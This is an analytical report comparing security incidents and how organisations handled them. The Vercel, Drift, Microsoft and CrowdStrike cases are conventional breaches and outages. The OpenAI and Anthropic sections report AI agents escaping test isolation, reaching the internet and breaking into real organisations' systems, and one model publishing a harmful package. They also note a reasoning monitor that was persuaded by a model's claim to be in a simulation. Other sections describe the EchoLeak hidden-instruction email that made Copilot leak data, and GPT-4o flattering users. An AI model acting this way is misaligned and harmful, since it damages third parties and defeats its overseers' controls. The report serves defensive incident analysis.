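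Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which stops anyone from reading its value later. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but they could still contain secrets, and Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens and database passwords among them as potentially exposed and to replace them first. The protection worked, but only for customers who knew about it and had turned it on. Optional safeguards like this are a common weakness of shared responsibility, because the supplier can truthfully say that the customer could have used them.

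Vercel responded quickly once the incident was public. On 19 April it published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app, whose compromise had potentially affected hundreds of users at many organisations. It did so to let other organisations check whether their staff had connected the app, which those with an inventory of connected apps could have done in minutes.

Over the next four days, Vercel searched its logs more widely, including records of who had read which variables. It found a few more accounts that the attacker had compromised. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of a break-in that seemed unrelated to the April incident or to Vercel's systems. Without those logs, Vercel couldn't have found the first group or separated it from the second. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after announcing it.

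Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project or account would not make them safe, because a stolen password would still work on the system it belongs to, so they had to replace the passwords first. GitGuardian found that most leaked keys from 2022 still worked four years later, which suggests that some customers probably did not replace theirs.

The attacker got into Vercel through a connection that an employee had made to an outside app, and closing that connection would have required no special skill. Vercel describes the attacker as "highly sophisticated", citing the attacker's speed and detailed knowledge of Vercel's products. That description may fit what the attacker did once inside. Vercel doesn't give the date of the first break-in, so it's impossible to say how long the attacker went unnoticed.

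### Salesloft Drift and its customers' access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens that let Drift read and update the records its customers kept in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. In August 2025 attackers stole those tokens.

The timeline below combines accounts by Krebs on Security (2025), the security companies Field Effect and Wiz, and Google's threat researchers. The first three all relay Google's findings. The information about the mailboxes comes from Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.

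| August 2025 | What happened | Practice that was missing or held |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Attackers begin copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Missing: protection of the tokens at Salesloft, and limits on where they would work |
| 9 | They open a small number of Google mailboxes connected to Drift | Missing: the same limits on a second product |
| 18 | The theft is still going on | Missing: detection, after ten days |
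| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce and asks customers to reconnect | Held: revocation. Missing: a clear warning |
| 26 | Google warns publicly that attackers have used stolen tokens | Held: investigation by an outside party |
| 28 | Google confirms that the thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection | Missing: a full list of affected tokens at the start |

Salesloft's first notice is the most avoidable failure here. It said that Salesloft had found "a security issue" and that customers should reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. As Krebs on Security points out, it didn't mention that someone had already stolen them. A customer who followed the instructions would have locked the attackers out, but would have had no particular reason to search its logs for what they had taken, or to replace any passwords stored in its Salesforce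 records. Customers lost six days in this way. (Field Effect dates Salesloft's confirmation of the breach to 19 August, which would make it seven.)

Salesloft may not have known on 20 August how far the theft had gone, but it could still have told customers to replace the credentials of every outside app connected to Drift, not only Salesforce, as Wiz later did.

In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, a Google analyst puts the number of "potentially impacted" organisations at more than 700. That figure includes every organisation that was exposed, and the attackers may not have taken something valuable from each. They used a program to automate the copying, so each additional victim took very little effort. This was a common-cause failure, because a single cause exposed many separate businesses with separate security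 teams.

Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself. A customer could have chosen Salesforce carefully, required two-factor authentication for every employee and set every file permission correctly, and still lost data through Drift. A company that had stopped using Drift without deleting its connection to Salesforce would also have been exposed.

Some customers kept the attackers out. Okta, which sells identity services, reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. A thief can copy a token but will usually have to use it from a different address. The rule wouldn't help if the attackers worked from the supplier's own servers. We also can't tell from Okta's account how many other thefts such a rule prevented.

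Still, the reasoning is sound, and it applies to the Claude connector, which needs an exception to such a rule. Limiting the exception to Anthropic's addresses keeps most of the protection that an administrator would lose by removing the rule out of frustration.

The platform owners also helped. Salesforce disabled its connections with Salesloft's products and removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's connection to its mail service. One company could protect hundreds of customers at once, including any that hadn't read the notice. This is an advantage of a large platform, but the same central position causes trouble when the platform's owner is at fault.

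### OpenAI and the warnings before Hugging Face

AI companies test how well their models can hack, so they know which safeguards a model needs before release. They turn off some of the usual safeguards during these tests to measure what the model can do. Security during the tests therefore depends mostly on how well the test environment is isolated.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from such a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed this on 21 July and published two longer accounts on 26 August: a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In the technical report, OpenAI is unusually frank about what staff saw beforehand.

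| 2026 | What happened | Practice that was missing or held |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which it was allowed to do | Missing: a route for passing this on to the people who handle incidents |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' messages in a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop | Held: detection. Missing: a rule for when to stop |
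| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials | Held: containment |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Missing: a full understanding of the cause before restarting |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Missing: live monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it | Held: the victim's own monitoring |
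| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. It connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company | Held: detection and notification, but late |

On 17 July, between the events in the last two rows of the table, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet realised that its own models were responsible. The two companies realised this three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of those credentials.

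OpenAI had tested the barriers around its models, but the models got through using flaws that nobody knew about, and it's hard to blame the company for not fixing those. By late May, however, some of its staff had seen that the barriers were failing, and this information never reached the right people in a form they could use. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance, although on-call staff had investigated the board a week earlier. The leaders therefore repaired the damage they could see and let the tests restart, and agents regained internet access the next day.

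The decision on 27 June looks like an obvious mistake now, but it may not have looked like one at the time. A company that tests models' hacking abilities will get many alerts about hacking, and most presumably come from models doing what the test asks. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, a better rule for handling them would have helped on-call staff more than better judgement.

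OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the problem, but it did not cover these tests. The tool uses AI to read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and before the incident it covered much of the company's training and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has been improving its monitoring with the incident in mind, so a fairer test would use the version that was running in June.

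OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse what the models did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This leaves out the sighting in May, the decision in June and the outage in early July, so the public account of those failures comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing them.

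### Anthropic and an unchecked assumption

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether something similar had happened in its own hacking tests. A week later, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during those tests. The first break-in was in April.

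These tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that specialises in such work. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected, so nobody had to defeat a safeguard to reach the internet. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says that neither knew about the connection until the July review. Trying to open a public website from one of the test machines would probably have exposed the mistake, but each company could assume that the other had checked.

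Anthropic responded quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, found all three incidents by Friday, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday. It reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. One practice that worked was keeping the tests on separate machines with no access to customers' data or Anthropic's own sensitive systems.

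Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which helps to explain why detection had taken about three months. Sampling is useful for estimating how often common events happen, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious ones. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. If it had checked a random 1% of these runs, the chance of missing all six would have been 0.99⁶, or 94%. With a random 10% sample, the chance would still have been 53%.

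The full search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling records for METR to review, and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

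In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide programme to strengthen its security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new features. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had money, staff and attention from senior managers that most organisations lack, but it had directed them mainly at its own systems, and the tests that went wrong were running on a partner's systems.

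Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. OpenAI also had to correct its first statement, which had described one of the models as "pre-release" although OpenAI had never meant to release it. A company that discloses an incident within days will get some things wrong, but that is acceptable for the sake of warning people early, provided that it publishes the corrections.

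Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation isn't always an option. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking the isolation wouldn't have helped. They would have needed clear limits on what the model could do and a monitor able to stop it.

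### Comparing the failures

In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The same caution applies to Vercel and Drift, though comparing the incidents can suggest where to look.

| | Vercel | Drift | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
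| Ownership | An employee connected the tool; who approved it, if anyone, is unclear | Customers approved the connection, but Salesloft held the tokens | Some staff saw the warnings, while others decided on the restart | Neither company confirmed that the tests were isolated |
| Access | One employee's account led to customers' stored passwords | Tokens opened sales records and some mailboxes | Many tests shared one internal service | Test machines could reach the whole internet |
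| Monitoring | Logs were good enough to find further victims | Salesloft noticed after 12 days | Staff noticed early, but the tests went on | Sampling missed the incidents for three to seven months |
| Response | Named the compromised app on the day of disclosure | Cut off the tokens, but didn't at first say they were stolen | Stopped the tests on finding the new activity | Stopped the tests on the first day of the review |
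| Main changes | Safer default settings and a clearer overview of stored variables | Platforms disabled the connections | Wider monitoring and clearer rules for stopping | Required checks for outside testers and live blocking |

In every column, responsibility passed from one group to another and nobody checked the handover. At Vercel and among Drift's customers, the handover was to a small supplier that had access to a much larger company's data. An integrated vendor stack would have reduced that risk, because customers don't have to give another company a token to use an assistant built into their mail service. However, OpenAI ran its own tests on its own systems, and the information still didn't get from one team to another. Buying everything from one supplier removes some handovers between companies, but customers can't see how well the supplier's own teams communicate.

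Anthropic has since taken on the responsibility that it and Irregular had each left to the other, and says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is close to CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each component. Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to verifying the isolation before every evaluation. They must also check that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere for a solution. They must tell the model what it may not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because the description may be false.

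OpenAI's most useful change is probably its new rule for the most severe monitoring alerts. The people on call have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, they could let a suspicious test continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. In the same situation, the new rule would require them to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false, provided that it counted as severe enough. OpenAI is also setting out which teams must respond to such incidents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

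If false alarms are common, the rule will cause many needless interruptions, and staff may start dismissing alerts to avoid them. Anthropic has had this problem in training its models. Its automated checks flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings and those tasks stayed in use. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

For customers, Vercel is introducing stronger defaults for stored variables, an overview of all of a team's variables and an activity log that is easier to search. The safer defaults will probably protect more customers than the advice in its bulletin, because they also protect those who never read it. In the Drift case, the platforms' emergency measures stopped the theft but didn't address other apps that hold similar tokens. Each customer still has to decide which of those apps it needs and what they may access.

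Disclosure and outside review also led directly to the discovery of other incidents. Hugging Face's public account of its break-in helped OpenAI recognise its own part in it. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing records for METR exposed the incident that the search had missed. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of their break-ins only because of this sequence of events. This is good evidence that publishing incidents helps other organisations find their own, though it comes from one summer and a handful of companies.

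Anthropic gave its outside reviewers more freedom than OpenAI gave its own. METR's agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. A reviewer with that much freedom can investigate why a warning led to no action, as well as what a model did afterwards.

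Few of these changes have had a real test yet, but Anthropic ran its new monitors on the incident transcripts. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. A separate set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor accepted Claude's argument that it was in a simulation.

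## Incident reports: failures inside integrated vendor stacks

An integrated vendor stack removes many of the connections that attackers used at Vercel and Drift. But when the stack itself fails, customers depend on the vendor to notice the fault, fix it and tell them about it. The vendor can often fix the fault for everyone at once, which is an advantage if it acts quickly.

### A stolen key to Microsoft's email

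In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 people connected with them, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually good evidence about a large supplier. The board, a US government panel that included members from outside government, consulted 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation.

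When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity service issues an access token and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The email service trusts tokens with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so they could make their own tokens. Because they never had to sign in, strong passwords and multi-factor authentication would not have stopped them.

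The key should have stopped working long before. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for old keys that were still active. A consumer key also shouldn't have opened an organisation's mailbox. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, at customers' request, without properly updating the software that tells them apart. Together, the stolen key and this flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. This fits the common-cause model because the same key could defeat every customer's safeguards.

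| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Microsoft misses its planned date for retiring the key |
| May 2023 | The hackers start reading customers' email |
| 16 June | The US State Department reports suspicious activity to Microsoft |
| 24 June | Microsoft revokes the key |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the hackers have been making their own tokens |
| 3 July | Microsoft completes its main repairs |
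| 11 July | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| 6 September | Microsoft says the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a file saved when software crashes |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |

(The board doesn't explain why Microsoft revoked the key two days before it understood the attack.)

Microsoft cut off the hackers eight days after the State Department's report, and no customer had to install anything. The hackers almost immediately went back to phishing for the same mailboxes, which suggests the repair had locked them out.

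A Microsoft customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual emails, and its staff had written their own alert to search that log. They investigated even though the alert had raised false alarms before. Few, if any, of the other victims had this log. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that hackers had taken its data two days earlier, but according to later records, the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft could turn on better logging for victims from then on, but it couldn't supply earlier records it hadn't kept.

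Other customers could have bought the log and watched it too. That would have helped them notice the hackers but not keep them out. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard that smaller organisations would struggle to analyse so much data. Customers could have kept their most sensitive correspondence out of the service, but none could have retired the key or corrected the flaw. TechTarget notes that Microsoft dealt with the licensing restriction in September 2023. The board wants all cloud providers to include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

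The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Its comparison with other suppliers is the strongest support for this. Google records many of the tokens it issues, so it can reject one it didn't issue. Oracle gives each customer separate keys, which limits the damage from a theft. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, but they are good evidence that a supplier could have prepared for a stolen key.

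The board found that Microsoft checked tokens with several different software libraries, which made consistent checks harder and complicated the repair. It recommends using the same libraries throughout. Birman and Schneider's argument for identical software therefore also applies within a supplier.

The board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. Microsoft realised soon after its September post that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it left the explanation uncorrected for six months. It told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, with good reason, since customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also believe it had fixed the problem. Microsoft had investigated 46 theories, and when the review ended it still didn't know how the hackers got the key.

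### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after Russian intelligence broke into its corporate email, and again after the board's report. In his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2024), accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised and promised to act on all 16 recommendations that applied to the company.

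The chief executive, Satya Nadella, took overall responsibility for security. Microsoft also appointed deputy security chiefs to oversee engineering teams and, as Computer Weekly reported, set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council. It has added deputies for suppliers, business functions and compliance with EU law, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). A central register now records the company's risks. Most parts of the company now have someone accountable for security, although an outsider can't tell how often a deputy manages to delay a product.

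Smith reported that Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers in one financial year and planned to add another 800 positions in the next. The better-known figure, the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, mostly describes people whom Microsoft moved from other work. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) explains the figure as 34,000 people working for 11 months. It measures effort, so it can't show how much safer the products became.

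Microsoft also tied pay to security, in line with the board's call to hold senior leaders accountable. According to its 2025 proxy statement, a document for shareholders, security determines 10% of Nadella's yearly cash bonus. For the year to June 2025, he scored 140% on security, where 100% meets the target and 200% is the maximum. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so he earned about $1.05 million for security and could have earned anything from nothing to $1.5 million. That is a modest incentive next to his target stock award of $50 million that year. The measures for the stock that matured at the end of the year included cloud revenue, use of Teams and visits to LinkedIn, but not security.

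The 140% was also a judgement by Microsoft's own directors. One of their reasons was the 34,000 engineers, a number Smith had given Congress before the bonus year began.

Microsoft's latest update, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says that three of the initiative's objectives have reached their targets, three are nearly complete and 12 have made significant progress. In November 2025, none of the 28 objectives had been listed as finished, five were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. If there are still 28, ten are in none of these groups, compared with 11 eight months earlier. Progress has been steady but not fast for what Microsoft calls the largest cybersecurity project in history.

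Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. These changes are probably valuable, because reducing the attack surface ranked first in Woods and Seymour's review. Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication now protects 99.97% of user-device combinations. But it does little to stop attacks like the one in 2021, when the same hackers got into Microsoft's network by stealing a token from the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought. More than 99% of full-time staff have completed mandatory training, but given the phishing trials, this is weak evidence of how they behave.

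Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, found it "difficult to say from the outside" whether the initiative was working. It also recalled that Microsoft had promised quarterly reports, but the July 2026 report was only the fourth. An outside body could help settle the question by checking whether Microsoft has adopted the controls that would have stopped the 2023 attack. The board wanted the US government's cybersecurity agency to run this check every year for all major providers and publish the results.

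### Copilot and the email that gave it orders

Customers buy an integrated stack partly because its assistant comes with the supplier's own safeguards. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to bypass the safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named the method EchoLeak.

Goldman (2025) outlines an attack on Microsoft Copilot in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email, finds internal information that the recipient can access and passes it to the attacker. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything. This is a prompt injection in which Copilot is the confused deputy.

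Microsoft rated the flaw critical and, as SecurityWeek reports, repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But the repair took five months. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, then found related problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called five months very slow for such a flaw and blamed the delay partly on the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of attack to them. Dealing with the stolen email key had taken eight days. One difference is that Microsoft could cancel the key, whereas a language model has no equivalent switch to make it ignore orders in an email.

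Microsoft thanked Aim and said it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. That may well be true, since Aim kept its findings private until the repair was complete. But the statement rests on Microsoft's own investigation, and customers have few ways to check it.

The secrecy also prevented customers from deciding, for five months, to restrict Copilot until it was safe. But publishing earlier would have shown attackers how to use the flaw. Warning customers privately might have been a reasonable compromise, but with so many companies involved, the warning would probably have leaked.

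A customer could have limited the damage in advance by tightening file permissions or withholding Copilot from staff who handle the most sensitive documents, but it couldn't have fixed Copilot itself or learned from Microsoft that Copilot needed fixing.

An assembled system may have been no safer. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects this kind of theft wherever a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Claude connected to the same mailbox has all three if it can send email. Gruss, whose company sells protection for AI agents, also thought the problem extended well beyond Microsoft. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that integration doesn't solve prompt injection, but it gives little reason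 to think integration makes the problem worse.

### Copilot and the labels it ignored

Integrated platforms can also fail without an attacker. In early 2026, Copilot Chat processed some emails labelled confidential, even though companies had set a policy to stop Copilot from processing them.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's notice of 3 February that a "code issue" had let Copilot use items with sensitivity labels in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. Customers had first reported the fault on 21 January, almost two weeks before the notice. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* adds that Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February and hadn't finished by mid-month. Microsoft didn't say how many organisations were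 affected.

In a BBC report carried by the Sri Lankan news site Ada Derana, Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". That is a fair point, since Copilot was showing people emails they had written themselves, which is much less serious than showing them a colleague's. But the policy was meant to control what the AI may process as well as who may read it. A law firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from a case would have broken its promise without knowing.

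TechRepublic stresses that customers had set up their labels and policies correctly. The same company makes the labels, the policy, the mailbox and the assistant, and the four still didn't work together. The bug is a reason to test such internal connections instead of assuming they work, though one bug doesn't prove that Geer and colleagues were right about their neglect.

That test takes little work. An administrator can put a labelled message with a made-up project name in each mail folder, ask Copilot about the project, and repeat this every week. The test has to include the folders that people forget, because a message in the inbox alone would have missed this fault. A customer who found the problem could have turned off Copilot Chat, but only Microsoft could fix how it handled the label.

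### One faulty update, millions of crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches individual computers for attacks. Falcon isn't part of Microsoft's stack, and many companies run it on Windows because they want a separate security supplier. The outage it caused in July 2024 shows a danger that any supplier creates when it updates software on all its customers' computers at once, as Microsoft also does. The outage therefore doesn't support choosing systems assembled from several vendors' products over integrated ones.

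At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a small file listing new signs of attack for Falcon to look for. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the file made Falcon examine 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it shouldn't have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The mismatch had gone unnoticed because earlier files hadn't used the 21st item, and the software that checked new files also had a bug.

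CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This was by far the fastest central response among these cases, but it did little for computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to start them in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. They also needed the recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows customers' computers were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

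When a bad update has disabled the customer's computers, the customer needs people who can repair them.

Some customers ran an older version of Falcon so that others would find the bugs first. This didn't help, because customers could delay updates to the program itself but not to these files. They could have kept recovery keys somewhere that would survive the crash and practised restoring computers by hand. They could also have run a few essential computers on another operating system or security product to keep some work going.

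CrowdStrike apologised and added the missing checks. It also began to release these files in stages and gave customers some control over when they receive them. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of its customers' computers and waited for results, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But waiting delays protection against attacks that are already under way. Microsoft announced a Windows feature for repairing computers remotely when they won't start.

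Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that Delta had turned down its help and that their contract capped CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million. Delta sued. Whatever the courts decide, a customer that can't bear a loss of this size shouldn't count on its supplier to pay for it.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can also change a product deliberately. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI rewrote the model's instructions within about two days and began to restore the previous version on 28 April, three days after the release was complete. The company later said it hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its standard tests had looked good, and it released the update even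 though some expert testers felt something was off.

A change that weakened security by making a model more obedient to hidden instructions could reach customers in the same way as one that made it more flattering. Customers might also notice it much later, since users are more likely to complain about strange answers than about an attack they can't see.

Changing a chatbot's instructions alone can have a large effect. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and monitor the chatbot around the clock. The supplier's own change control had failed, and this became public only because Grok's answers were so odd.

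A company that builds its own assistant can often request a specific dated version of a model, which protects it from unannounced updates until the supplier retires that version. A company that uses a finished product can still run the same test emails through it every week. This would detect a change in behaviour within days, though only the supplier could undo it.

### When a government orders customers to stop

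On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department and some others had six months to phase it out. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a contractor setting limits on military work. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

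Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it challenged the government's measures in court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in late March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's separate decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. So for several weeks, an agency that used Claude couldn't be sure it would still be allowed to in the summer.

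The supplier had no technical fault to repair. No customer could have prevented the dispute or continued to use Claude against a valid order. A downloaded model is safer from a supplier's decisions, but a government can forbid its use too.

Agencies could, however, have made Claude easy to replace. Reuters reported within days that the State Department had moved its in-house chatbot from Claude to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model almost a year old. The department owned the application and rented only the model, so it could change the model without rebuilding the application. A quick switch is safer if the customer has already run its security tests on a second model, as part of an exit plan like those DORA requires.

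An integrated stack could make this easier or harder. Microsoft by then offered Claude as well as OpenAI's models in some Copilot products, and said it could continue to do so for customers other than the Defense Department. A customer of such a stack can change models and keep its sign-in service, file permissions and logs. But it may depend on Anthropic without a contract with the company, so its inventory should list the models inside the products it buys. If the order had concerned Microsoft, the same customer would have had far more to replace.
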